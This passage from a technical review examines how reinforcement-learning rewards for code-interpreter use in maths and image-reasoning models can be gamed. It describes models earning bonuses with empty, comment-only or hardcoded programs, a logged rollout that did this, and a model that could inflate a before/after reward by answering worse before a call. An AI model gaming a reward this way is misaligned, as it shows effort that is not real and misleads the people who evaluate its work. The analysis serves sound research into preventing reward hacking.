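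A good check doesn't improve the answer if the model ignores the result. Xu and colleagues found that mathematics models often kept to their own reasoning when the code contradicted it, so u can be low. Solutions in which a check overturns a wrong answer could therefore be valuable training examples, because they show the model acting on the code's output.

In an example from *ToRL*, a problem about twelve numbered balls, the model's prose reasoning gave balls 2, 10 and 13, although no ball had the number 13. The model then wrote a program to verify this, got 3, 10 and 12, and changed its answer. Both sets of numbers add up to 25, so a program that only added them again would not have revealed the mistake. The model's program instead printed its own list of balls, which could differ from the one in the prose.

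The AIMO-2 filter might well have rejected that solution. Although the numbers 3, 10 and 12 do not appear together in the earlier text, which points to a novel calculation, the model introduces the program to verify its solution, and the judge had to choose "verification" in doubtful cases. *ToRL* similarly measures only code written before the final answer, which leaves out later checks, even one that corrects the answer as this one did.

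Xu and Wang test confirming calls as training data most directly, because they deliberately added such calculator calls to their Countdown examples. After supervised training alone, the model trained on solutions with a confirming call got 35.8% right on the first attempt, compared with 26.4% for the model trained without a tool. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Afterwards, the model with the calculator solved 74.0% of the puzzles at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 66.6% for the model without it. Xu and Wang credit the tool with reducing errors in both computation and verification.

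Countdown suits confirming calls unusually well because finding the right expression takes a search, while one line of code can show whether a candidate is correct. The experiment also compared confirming calls only with no calls. Examples in which a program did the searching might have taught the model more.

### Do stronger models check more?

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on SymBench, a collection of mathematical, logical and other symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of them, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 10.3%. A judge model found verification in at least 96% of Qwen3-8B's responses and in a smaller share of the other two models' responses.

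Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Qwen3-8B differs from the others in more than how often it checks. It is a reasoning model, and the judge found every behaviour more often in its responses than in the other models' responses. Working backwards from the goal and setting subgoals also appeared in at least 96% of Qwen3-8B's responses. The judge counted checks on intermediate results as verification, so that category is broader than code that confirms an answer.

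Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also changed the training data, which gives better evidence. They followed the method in *ReTool*, but had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the example solutions for the cold start to include four behaviours: verification, abandoning failed attempts, setting subgoals and working backwards. The table gives average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

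| Model | Cold start | Cold start with added behaviours | After reinforcement learning | The same, with added behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.9 | 36.8 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.1 | 35.2 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 45.1 | 74.0 | 65.6 |

The two weaker models improved, but the strongest, Qwen3-8B, got worse. The reason may be that it already checked its work in nearly every response and had little to gain from further examples, but Payoungkhamdee and colleagues point to other causes. Supervised training made its responses much shorter, and after reinforcement learning, the version trained with the added behaviours used words such as "wait" and "check" less often than the version trained without those behaviours. When they repeated the cold start with the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not been through the later stages of training, the added behaviours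 improved its average score by about 7%.

The experiment added all four behaviours together, so the gains and losses cannot be attributed to verification alone. But the results make a single rule for every model hard to defend, because examples with a lot of checking appear to help a model that seldom checks its work and may harm one that already checks it.

Pushing Qwen3-8B to check more after it had been trained barely changed its mathematics score. Each time the model was about to stop reasoning and write its code, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues replaced the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "check", which forced it to continue. With two insertions, it scored 28.8% on SymBench's mathematical tasks, compared with 28.9% without them. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 18.6% to 23.9%. But inserting "wait" or "let" instead raised the distilled model's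 score by similar amounts, so the extra reasoning probably mattered more than the instruction to check.

Capable models spend many of their code calls on checking when the task requires it. In *Code2Math*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model explores with Python to turn an existing mathematics problem into a harder one. They sorted 646 Python calls from 100 runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 221 (34.2%) were used to verify results or test edge cases. Searches for constructions, counterexamples and suitable parameters together made up 43.3%.

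This count has limited relevance to training data for solving problems. A model inventing a problem often has no settled answer to confirm, and it uses checks to decide whether to keep an idea. Many of the ideas will be wrong, so e in the formula is high. The count also doesn't show how many of the 221 checks changed the outcome.

### Alternatives to discarding solutions

A redundant check is a poor reason to discard an otherwise good solution, and one less wasteful option is to edit the solution. *CoRT* does this through "hint engineering", in which the team inserted short hints at chosen points in a model's reasoning and let it continue from there. With some hints, the team told the model to use Python when it was starting a tedious calculation by hand. With others, they told it to trust a Python result that it was about to work out again in prose. The second kind addresses the reverse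 of confirming code, in which the text repeats what the program has already calculated. The team prepared only 30 examples this way, by hand, so the method depends more on careful selection than on volume.

Another option is to limit how many programs the model can run. In later rounds of data generation, Moshkov and colleagues told the model its limit, chosen at random from 1 to 8 for each problem, and after every run a message gave the number remaining. They discarded solutions that tried to exceed the limit, and the trained model learned to stay within it. Under a tight limit, checking the greatest common divisor of 5 and 13 uses up a run that the model may need later. This approach does not require a judge to distinguish useful checks from useless ones, but it does not reward useful checks either.

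Code used for checking can also improve training data without appearing in it. In *Code2Math*, two further agents had to accept each new problem as solvable and harder than the original. Guo and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models on solutions written in ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Adding the new problems to the original ones raised the average score over three years of the AIME from 39.9% to 44.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.6% to 60.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may be due to the larger number of problems.

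If a team filters solutions by content, it is better to check whether the program could have contradicted the prose than whether its result is new. Bare comments, fixed messages and hardcoded answers fail that test and can be removed. An independent recount passes, and a solution in which the recount corrected a mistake is among the last a team should discard. For a problem like finding the greatest common divisor of 5 and 13, removing only the program and its output would be enough, since the prose already explains why the answer is 1.

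## What is gained by dropping, conditioning or scaling the reward for running code?

Filtering the training examples affects only how a model behaves at the start of reinforcement learning. If that training rewards running code, it can bring back the empty programs that the filter removed. The simplest remedies change this reward without examining any program. Developers can grant it only when the final answer is correct or vary it with the difficulty of the problem, but only dropping it stops rewarding empty code altogether.

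### Rewarding only the final answer

Feng and colleagues gave their mathematics model no reward for running code, but it still wrote more code as training progressed. After 400 training steps, nearly 98% of its responses to AIME problems contained code, and the responses had almost five times as many lines of code as before reinforcement learning. The model also began writing code earlier in its responses. It scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, while a comparison model trained without an interpreter scored 40.0% after 1,080 steps.

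Among incorrect responses, the share whose last program ran without error fell during training, so the model kept attempting programs that could crash. An execution reward would have discouraged those attempts.

Longer programs can still be decorative. Feng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the purpose of each program, and the main labels were calculation and verification. They present the labels as word clouds, which don't show how much of the verification could have changed an answer.

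Useless code can also spread because it appears in correct rollouts. Suppose two of eight rollouts for the divisibility problem are correct. One used the counting loop, and the other worked out 401 in prose and then ran `print(401)`. Both get an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces the useless print along with the sound reasoning. If such prints were equally common in right and wrong solutions, the reinforcement and the penalties would roughly cancel. But a model may well add a closing print mainly when its reasoning has gone smoothly. Hardcoded answers would then appear mostly in correct rollouts, so training could make them more common.

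The opposite risk is that the model stops using code. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used one software framework to train models on six kinds of task. In image reasoning, tool use fell to zero within a few training steps unless the reward encouraged it. A model that wrote database queries cut its calls after several dozen steps, while a web-research model made many more. Their explanation is that a model can learn to predict the result of a simple query, but not the contents of a web page.

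The model's starting point probably matters too. Feng and colleagues' model had a cold start, while the image model in the *DeepEyesV2* pilot had none and stopped writing code when it was rewarded only for its answers.

Using tools less does not necessarily make a model's answers worse. Jiang and colleagues' image model, trained on accuracy alone, still improved from 70.4% to 78.8% on V\*, a test of finding small details in pictures. It reached 82.7% when the reward also encouraged tool use.

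*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* examines what an outcome reward teaches by testing two image models throughout training, with and without a crop-and-zoom tool. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, had no earlier training with this tool. Its accuracy rose from 41.9% to 65.4% with the tool and from 48.4% to 63.4% without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on the tool.

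The model mainly learned to avoid being misled by the tool. On questions it could solve unaided, the share of calls that led to a wrong answer fell from 39.8% to 4.4%. On questions it could not, the share that led to a right answer rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. The second comparison slightly understates the improvement, because the questions left unsolved became harder as the model improved.

The model trained with the outcome reward also failed to make some useful calls. From three of the tests, the researchers collected 370 questions that the model got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong after training with the tool available. It made no call on 271 of them. The researchers inspected 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. On 37 of the 99 questions where it did call the tool, the crop showed the necessary evidence, but the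 model still answered wrongly. These errors resemble the mathematics solutions that ignored a correct program.

### Requiring a correct answer

A natural response to missing tool calls is a bonus that only correct answers can earn, but the exact condition matters. In *VERLTOOL*, Jiang and colleagues describe the mathematics reward as combining accuracy with an incentive to use Python. But the published formula gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then deducts another 0.25 from every wrong answer. Neither part depends on whether the model used a tool.

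As printed, the formula is an outcome reward with a slightly different scale. The group-relative calculation removes this difference, because scores of 1 and −1.25 give the same advantages as 1 and −1. The trained model averaged 61.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 61.1% for ToRL's model, but this result is not evidence about the effect of a tool incentive unless the training software differed from the formula. If the deduction was meant for wrong answers without a call, a model could avoid it by adding an empty call to every wrong answer.

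The DeepEyes bonus rewards successful tool calls in correct responses. Song and colleagues applied a bonus of this kind to their own 7-billion-parameter image-reasoning model, which writes Python, and they print the log of one rollout that exploited it. The model correctly answered 5, then added a code block containing only a comment that the task needed no code. The log records a tool success rate of 100% and a total score of 1.8, despite a format score of −1.

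Song and colleagues also compared rewards across seven sets of image questions, two of them mathematical. A turn is one round of reasoning, with or without code.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average turns | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cold start only) | 62.6 | 1.71 | 23.0 | 41.4 |
| Answer and format | 66.8 | 1.42 | 28.6 | 46.5 |
| The same, plus the DeepEyes bonus | 65.6 | 2.26 | 26.6 | 46.3 |
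| The same, plus Song and colleagues' full reward | 68.1 | about 1.35 | 29.6 | 46.8 |

The DeepEyes bonus added nearly one turn per question and lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.4% on V\* but fell from 89.0% to 83.1% on CountBench, a test of counting objects. Extra calls apparently worked better for questions about small details than for counting. Each reward has only one reported result per test, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

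The crop-and-zoom experiments help explain how a bonus for correct answers can still do harm. The number of answers a tool corrects depends on how many questions the model fails without the tool, how often it calls the tool on those questions, and how often a call leads to the right answer. The number the tool spoils depends on the corresponding figures for questions the model can already solve.

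With the 0.1 bonus for correct responses that called the tool, Qwen2.5-VL called it much more often on both kinds of question, so both corrections and new errors increased. Its success rate on the questions it failed without the tool rose only modestly. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which had already been trained with the tool.

The balance between answers corrected and answers made wrong by calling the tool gets worse as a model improves. In the run without a bonus, the trained Qwen2.5-VL's calls corrected 13.2% of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong and made wrong 4.4% of those it would have got right. If those rates held for every question, calling the tool each time would do more harm than good once the model could solve more than about 75% of the questions unaided. This threshold is rough because the rates come only from questions on which the model chose to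 call the tool.

### Giving full marks for one call

*S1-VL*, the image-reasoning model that stopped calling tools, shows how a reward meant to limit calls can end them. Its developers first set the reward at

R = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

where the efficiency score was the same for one call as for none. The consistency score tipped the balance. It checked whether the reasoning supported the answer and, if the model had cropped the image, whether the crop contained the necessary evidence. A response without a call avoided the second check, so it could more easily get a high score.

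In the revised reward, the efficiency score has a weight of 0.1 and is now 0 without a call. A separate bonus for making a call also has a weight of 0.1. A single call therefore adds 0.2 to the reward, while a bad crop can lower it by at most 0.15 through the consistency score. On these figures, even a response with a useless crop scores slightly higher than the same response with no crop.

The developers report steadier rewards and no further collapse. They do not report how many of the restored calls helped or compare the accuracy of models trained with the two rewards. They also write that a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but the printed formula keeps the other terms, so a wrong answer with one call would still receive 0.2 for tool use.

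The main lesson for a mathematics model is that a bonus large enough to restore tool use will probably also be large enough to make an empty call worthwhile. The crop check would offer some protection in image reasoning, but it can't be applied to a Python program that prints 401, because the program produces no crop.

### Varying the bonus with difficulty

Song and colleagues tried to encourage code on hard problems and discourage it on easy ones. They measure difficulty by μ, the share of rollouts in the group that reach the correct answer. In addition to the rewards for accuracy and format, each rollout receives

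R_seq = w × d × (successful calls / all calls)

d = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(0.5 − μ))) − 0.2

where w is 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for a wrong one. The factor d is about 0.68 when nobody in the group solves the problem, 0.53 when a quarter of the rollouts do, and −0.08 when all of them do. It becomes negative once about 85% are correct, which in a group of eight means seven or eight rollouts.

The following table applies the formula to several kinds of rollout. A dash marks a combination that cannot occur.

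| Rollout | None correct | 25% correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, one call that runs | – | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Wrong answer, one call that runs | 0.34 | 0.27 | – |
| Wrong answer, one crash and one call that runs | 0.17 | 0.13 | – |

A call counts as successful if it runs, so a block of comments can earn the same as a real calculation. On a problem that no rollout solved, a wrong answer with one empty call earns 0.34. A rollout that also answers wrongly, but writes a serious program and fixes it after a crash, earns half as much. The DeepEyes condition would have given both nothing, so the new formula reopens a loophole on hard problems while closing one on easy problems.

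A second reward, for individual turns, adds to the problem. Each turn with failed code receives −0.5, plus a fifth of any penalty carried back from the next turn. A turn that runs cleanly receives 0. Song and colleagues then standardise these scores across the training batch. If 10% of turns fail and no penalties carry back, a clean turn gets an advantage of +0.33 and a failed one gets −3. By this formula, an empty block is slightly reinforced just because other programs crashed.

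#### Why the sign matters more than the size

The scaling of d has less effect than it appears to, because the group-relative calculation then rescales the sequence reward. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and two make an empty call while six make no call. If their format scores are equal and making no call counts as 0, the two rewards of 0.34 become advantages of +1.73, and the other six rollouts get −0.58. The advantages would be the same if d were 0.01.

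When all eight rollouts are correct and two make a call, the signs reverse. The two get −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, whereas a fixed bonus for correct answers would give them +1.73 and −0.58. The real gain from varying the bonus with difficulty is that it discourages empty calls on easy problems, where a conditional bonus encourages them. It also discourages independent checks, though these have little to correct when every rollout is already right.

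The formula doesn't distinguish one unnecessary call from ten, because it uses the proportion of calls that succeed. On an easy problem, a rollout whose calls all crash gets a sequence reward of 0, slightly higher than −0.08. The separate penalty for failed turns makes up for this.

One test by Song and colleagues is consistent with the idea that the sign of d matters most. They removed the subtraction of 0.2, so d fell to 0.12 on fully solved problems but never became negative. Tool use rose steadily during training while accuracy barely changed. When they instead made d change more steeply with difficulty, accuracy stayed about the same.

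#### What the higher score shows

Song and colleagues' full reward had the highest average accuracy, 68.1%, compared with 66.8% for the answer and format rewards alone. They say that the outcome reward leads to too little tool use, but their full reward led to slightly fewer turns on average. Two-thirds of the full reward's accuracy advantage comes from the two counting tests, where the model averaged exactly one turn per question. If the final answer counts as a turn, as their notation suggests, the model ran no separate round of code on those questions.

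The mathematical results give only slight support for the new reward. Accuracy was 1.0 point higher on MathVision and 0.3 points higher on MathVerse, with slightly more turns on both. Without the penalty for failed turns, accuracy with the same reward was 28.6% and 46.3%, no better than with the answer and format rewards. Song and colleagues don't report how often comment-only code appeared under each reward, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that the new reward prevented such code.

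#### A bonus that switches itself off

Jiang and colleagues used a different kind of scaling for their image model, taken from an earlier system, Pixel-Reasoner. Each response that calls a tool receives a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − s), where s is the share of responses to the same question that call one. The bonus stops once s reaches 30%. Separately, each call after the first deducts 0.05 from the reward.

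In a group of eight, a single rollout with a call would receive a bonus of about 0.09. If two rollouts made calls, each would receive 0.025, and if three or more did, none would receive a bonus. This keeps a model from abandoning the tool without pushing it to call on every question. A Python model could still meet the target with empty programs, but the bonus would not encourage them in much more than 30% of rollouts.

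Training with the reward gave 82.7% on V\*, compared with 78.8% for an accuracy reward alone. The tools were image operations such as zooming in, so the result doesn't show whether the same bonus would lead a model to write useful Python.

### Changing the advantage instead of the reward

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* changes the training algorithm to make mathematics models that write Python run code earlier in their solutions. Adding this preference to the reward often made training unstable with GRPO and similar algorithms, so the paper's method, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), adds a bias directly to the advantage. With ASPO, the model called the interpreter earlier and more often, with no loss of accuracy or training stability.

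Adding a bias after dividing by the group's standard deviation could work better than adding a bonus before it, because the division can magnify even a tiny bonus. A bias of 0.1 stays 0.1, so it can't outweigh the reward for solving a problem.

Code is worth running because it can do computations that are impractical in prose. A loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but working through each case in words would take millions. The paper also gives a formal proof that uses a function with random-looking outputs. If the output has m binary digits, a model that can't run the function has only a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of guessing it.

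A model that writes code earlier has fewer chances to hardcode or merely confirm an answer, because its prose may not yet contain one. But it could still put `print("checking")` at the start, or run a real calculation before analyzing the problem. Models may also learn to write code early without any special incentive, as Feng and colleagues' model did.

None of these methods distinguishes `print(401)` from the counting loop if both run at the same point in otherwise identical solutions. The table shows how each method would treat the three kinds of useless code from a mathematics model. Most entries are inferred from the formulas, because few experiments counted such programs.

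| Method | Trivial code | Hardcoded answers | Decorative code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | No bonus, but can persist in correct solutions | May spread if they mostly accompany correct answers | No bonus, but can persist in correct solutions |
| Bonus only with a correct answer | Earns the bonus when the prose is right | Earn the bonus when the prose is right | Earns the bonus when the answer is right |
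| Full marks for one call | One empty call is enough | One is enough | One call is enough; more cost a little |
| Bonus scaled by difficulty | Encouraged on hard problems, discouraged on easy ones | Encouraged on hard problems, even when wrong | Encouraged on hard problems, discouraged on easy ones |
| Bonus until 30% of rollouts make a call | Encouraged only while calls are rare | Encouraged only while calls are rare | Encouraged only while calls are rare |
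| Bias towards early code | Encouraged if it comes early | Less likely, as the prose may have no answer yet | Encouraged if it comes early |

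## Can a reward measure what the code contributed?

A reward can approximately measure what the code contributed, but all the methods described here can still give credit for code that does nothing. One method records the model's answer before and after a program runs during training and bases the reward on the difference. Others use advance estimates of which problems need a tool, or a second model that judges the outputs. Most of the tests involve image questions, where programs mainly crop or enlarge pictures.

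### Scoring the answer before and after a call

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, trained image models that write Python. (They are not the team behind *ReTool*.) Just before the model writes a program, the software cuts its reasoning short and makes it give an answer, a₁. After the model has received the output and reasoned about it, the software asks for another answer, a₂. An automatic checker gives each answer a score r, which is 1 if the answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if the checker cannot read it. The value of the call is

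Δ = r(a₂) − r(a₁)

For the divisibility problem, the possible cases look like this:

| What happens | Score before | Score after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose reaches 467, the loop returns 401, and the model accepts it | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Prose reaches 401 and the loop confirms it | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Prose reaches 401, a buggy program returns 467, and the model switches | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prose reaches 467 and the program prints 467 as a constant | −1 | −1 | 0 |

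When the prose is already right, a bare comment, a hardcoded 401 and a full recount all get a Δ of 0. The recount has a higher average Δ over many rollouts because it sometimes catches a mistake. If nothing else changes the answer, the average Δ is twice the change in accuracy, since a right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one. The check in the earlier example, which raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, would average about 0.15, while `print(401)` would average 0.

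The training algorithm then standardises Δ within each group of rollouts, so a Δ of 0 can still count for or against a call. If two of eight calls correct an answer and six change nothing, those six get an advantage of −0.58. If one call makes a correct answer wrong and seven change nothing, those seven get +0.38, even if their programs are empty. Feng and colleagues weight this advantage at 0.15 and the advantage from the final answer at 1.

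They also changed which parts of a response receive the final answer's advantage. Ordinary GRPO applies it to the whole response, but TACO applies it only to the parts it treats as responsible:

| Answer before and after the call | Reasoning before the call | Code and later text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | Receives the advantage | Receives it |
| Right both times | Receives it | Does not |
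| Right, then wrong | Does not | Receives it |
| Wrong both times | Receives it | Does not |

The published pseudocode differs slightly from this rule because it always assigns the advantage to the text after the call. Both versions treat the code the same way, so a redundant `print(401)` gets no credit for a correct answer.

The rule for answers that are wrong both times is more doubtful, because it protects `print("checking")` followed by a wrong answer as much as a serious attempt at a hard problem. It is meant to protect only the serious attempts, since penalizing failed programs on hard problems might teach the model to stop trying.

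TACO's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve sets of image questions, compared with 63.7% for the best comparable model that uses code or visual tools. Those models learned from different data, so experiments that changed one part of TACO are more informative. On five of the sets, the full method averaged 72.0%. Giving the final answer's advantage to the whole response lowered the average to 70.0% and the score on the visual mathematics problems from 35.8% to 33.4%.

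The effect of Δ itself is harder to isolate. The twelve-test average stayed between 67.7% and 68.1% as the weight of Δ varied from 0.05 to 0.5, and Feng and colleagues report no score with a weight of 0. Their cold start may also explain part of the result, because they removed examples that the starting model could already solve without tools.

### Can a model gain by holding back its answer?

Forcing an early answer gives the model an incentive to write the answer down early so that it can copy it. Feng and colleagues tested this with a variant that rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference. Its training reward rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below that of ordinary GRPO. The variant averaged 67.5% on the five tests, 4.5 points below the full method. When the reward is the difference, an answer copied into both places gains nothing because the two scores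 cancel.

The opposite strategy is more worrying. Since the first score is subtracted, a model can raise Δ by doing worse before the call.

Suppose all eight rollouts for the divisibility problem end with 401. Six reached 401 in prose and confirmed it with the loop, while the other two reached 467 in prose and used the loop to correct it. If their formatting is equally good, the final answer gives every rollout an advantage of 0. Δ gives the two corrected rollouts +1.73 and the other six −0.58. TACO applies this advantage to the whole response, so training reinforces the reasoning that led to 467 and discourages the reasoning that was right from the start. The weight of 0.15 makes the update smaller, but no other advantage in that group offsets it.

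A model could also earn the reward without making a mistake, by running `print("checking")` immediately and doing all its reasoning afterwards. The forced answer before the call would be a guess, probably wrong, and the later answer would be 401, so a program that computes nothing would earn +2. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Δ measures the combined effect of the code, its output and the reasoning that follows.

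Feng and colleagues defend TACO's reward partly with a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate progress. Under certain conditions, rewarding each change in a progress score does not alter which behaviour is best overall. But the theorem requires a reward for every change, including progress made before the call. A model that delayed its answer would then lose as much reward before the call as it gained later. TACO rewards only the later progress, and Feng and colleagues say that the theorem does not guarantee the behaviour of the full method.

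The experiments do not test whether models learn to hold back answers. Responses became about a tenth shorter during training, and the trained model was faster than its competitors on all five tests with speed measurements. This is evidence against many extra calls, but a model could also hold back an answer by moving its reasoning from before a call to after it, which need not make the response longer. A clearer sign of holding back would be a drop in the accuracy of the forced early answers on problems that the model can solve without a tool.

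The evaluation method that replaces an output with an irrelevant one would close this loophole, because both versions would include the later reasoning. But it would require a second continuation for each call tested, whereas TACO needs only two short answers per rollout. When a response contains several calls, TACO gives them all the same Δ, so useless calls can be rewarded because of a useful one.

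### Rewarding calls only where tools help

Before reinforcement learning, a developer can instead measure which questions a tool helps with. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for an 8-billion-parameter image model that uses Python to call tools for reading text, finding objects, counting and estimating depth.

The model first attempts each question 16 times without tools. If at most eight attempts are correct, it makes eight more with tools available but optional. The results determine the weight w of a bonus for using tools:

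| Result | w | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct attempts used a tool, and at most one did not | 0.5 | 8,460 |
| Exactly one correct attempt used a tool | 0.2 | 6,481 |
| 9 to 15 of the 16 attempts without tools were correct | 0 | 9,980 |

Mao and colleagues left out questions that the model always solved without tools and hard questions on which tools brought no clear benefit. The reward in training is

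R = A + 0.2F + wT − 0.05 × max(0, n − 6)

where A is 1 for a correct answer, F is 1 for a valid format and n is the number of calls. T is 1 if the answer is correct, the model made at least one call and no call failed.

If the model usually solves the divisibility problem in prose, w is 0 and `print(401)` earns no bonus, so the reward no longer encourages calls on easy problems. This also avoids a weakness in CodeDance, which scales the bonus by difficulty even though a hard problem may be too hard for the model with or without tools.

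The comparison with a uniform bonus is the best evidence that targeting matters. When Mao and colleagues set w to 0.2 for every question, the model did worse on all nine tests. It scored 77.0% instead of 85.9% on V\* and 50.6% instead of 68.7% on a set of real-world questions in Chinese. It also performed more useless operations, such as displaying the image again unchanged or rotating it for no reason. With no tool bonus, the model stopped making tool calls.

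The two bonuses differed in size as well as in targeting, since the uniform bonus was 0.2 and the targeted one could reach 0.5. But the targeted weights average about 0.22 over all the training questions, so the difference in size is unlikely to explain the gap.

However, this measure of need can count habitual tool calls as necessary ones. Suppose the model gets a question right in 8 of 16 attempts without tools. With tools available, it calls one every time out of habit and gets 4 of 8 right. Its accuracy is 50% either way, yet the question receives the highest weight because all four correct attempts used a tool. Mao and colleagues argue that a model able to answer directly would do so, since nothing has yet rewarded it for calling tools. But most of its cold-start examples used tools, which could create that habit. Comparing accuracy with and without tools would avoid the problem.

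The middle category is especially prone to chance. If a model always calls the interpreter and has a one-in-ten chance of getting a question right whatever it does, it will get exactly one correct answer in eight attempts 38% of the time.

The weights also stay fixed throughout training, so a model that learns to solve one of the 0.5 questions without a tool can still collect the bonus by adding a call. T does not depend on whether the call helped. The software rejects calls that return nothing, which would exclude a bare comment, but a mathematics version that accepted printed text would accept `print("checking")`. In the trained image model, calls that displayed an unchanged image occurred on fewer than 2% of the questions in each test, so this loophole had little visible effect there.

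Mao and colleagues also measured contribution when they built the cold-start examples. After each step, eight other models tried to answer the question from the evidence so far. The software dropped a solution path if their average score fell, or if it failed to rise for two steps in a row. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on these examples scored 77.0% on V\*, compared with 59.7% for one trained on a stronger model's correct solutions without this filter. The method suits images, where a clearer crop gives other models more information. In mathematics, code that only prints 401 could help them as much as code that computes it.

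### Letting a reference solution decide

ARCHER, the system that trains small models to use a calculator, judges need from a written solution instead of the model's own results. If the reference solution contains a calculation, Dixit and colleagues set the tool reward at

0.2 × call made + 0.2 × share of calls with an observation + 0.6 × share of calls whose observation is correct

Here a correct observation is whatever the calculator should return for the expression the model entered, whether or not that expression is right for the problem. If the reference contains no calculation, the reward is 1 without a call and 0.8 with one. Applied to the divisibility problem, the formula gives the following scores:

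| What the model enters | Calculation in the reference | No calculation in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| No call | 0 | 1 |
| An empty call with no observation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| An empty call that returns an error message | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| `401` | 1 | 0.8 |
| `333 + 200 - 2*66` | 1 | 0.8 |
| `333 + 200 - 66`, which gives the wrong answer | 1 | 0.8 |

These scores follow from the formula and assume that the calculator accepts a bare number. Because the calculator supplies the observation itself, almost any valid expression gets a full score, so the tool reward works largely as an execution reward despite its detail. It has a weight of 1, compared with 2 for a correct answer, and the model receives it even when the answer is wrong.

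The penalty for unnecessary calls may never have applied during training. The reference solutions come from GSM8K, which marks calculations in the text, and Dixit and colleagues kept for training only the 95% of examples that had a marked calculation their software could run. If they used the same examples for reinforcement learning, every problem counted as needing the calculator. The marks show where a person did arithmetic, including calculations as simple as 48/6, so a marked problem isn't necessarily one where the model needed help.

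The reward still raised accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.96% on GSM8K with the full method and 81.74% without the tool reward. The model also does not appear to have filled its calculator calls with constants. Dixit and colleagues found that the share of calls matching one in the reference solution in quantities, operation and position rose from 71% to 83% during reinforcement learning. A bare 401 contains no operation, so it should not count as a match. This may be partly because a smaller reward for using the same operations as the reference encouraged real calculations.

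### Asking another model

A developer can have another model judge whether an output was useful, instead of comparing answers. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter image model this way in *CodeV*. A 32-billion-parameter judge receives the question and the output of each call, usually a cropped image, and decides whether the output provides any useful evidence. The reward combines the average of these scores with a larger component for the correct answer. Obvious misuse, such as saving and reloading the image for no purpose, gets a negative score.

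The judge never receives the code or the model's reasoning. Hou and colleagues found that judging those directly was expensive and unreliable, and withholding them prevents a model from raising its score with persuasive text. This works well for crops, since a picture of the wrong object is easy to recognise. In mathematics it would remove the only evidence of what the code contributed, because `print(401)` and the counting loop return the same text.

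CodeV largely avoids the issue. On tasks that do not require searching an image, which would include most mathematics, its tool reward stays close to zero unless the model clearly misuses a tool.

The training made the crops much more relevant. On V\*, 68.0% of CodeV's responses were correct and included at least one crop showing something the question asked about, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes, although both models answered 84.8% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, which was not the judge used in training, assessed the crops, but its criterion was close to the training one, so some improvement was expected.

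Relevant crops did not necessarily determine the answers. Hou and colleagues masked every returned image, replaced it with noise or a random crop, or removed it. CodeV's written reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, but its final answer changed in 8% to 10%. DeepEyes's final answer changed in about 5%. CodeV had learned from the reward to find relevant evidence and react to it, but most of its answers would have been the same without that evidence.

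The choice of judge also matters a lot. The table shows average scores, and its last column shows scores on one of the visual mathematics tests included in the reasoning average.

| Reward | Perception | Reasoning | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 67.5 | 51.2 | 27.3 |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 68.7 | 52.4 | 23.7 |
| With the 32-billion-parameter judge | 69.7 | 54.2 | 33.6 |

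On MathVision, one judge lowered the score by 3.6 points and the other raised it by 6.3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be chance, but it is far larger than most gains attributed to better rewards.

Judging every call also takes a lot of computation. If CodeV's batch size of 256 counts questions, its 200 training steps produced about 410,000 rollouts, most of them probably with one or two outputs to judge. Hou and colleagues list this computation as a limitation and suggest training a reward model to approximate the judge. They also found that a model trained without a cold start exploited the tool reward when it was easy to earn, and stopped writing code when they added penalties.

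#### A reward model for whole solutions

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained such a reward model for text questions, including mathematics problems solved with Python. They generated solutions with a 7-billion-parameter model and had a language model repair the poor ones. Each repaired solution τ⁺ and its original τ⁻ formed a training pair. The reward model learned to give the repaired version a higher score by minimising

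−log σ(r(τ⁺) − r(τ⁻))

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, only solutions with at least a partly correct answer can earn this score as a bonus.

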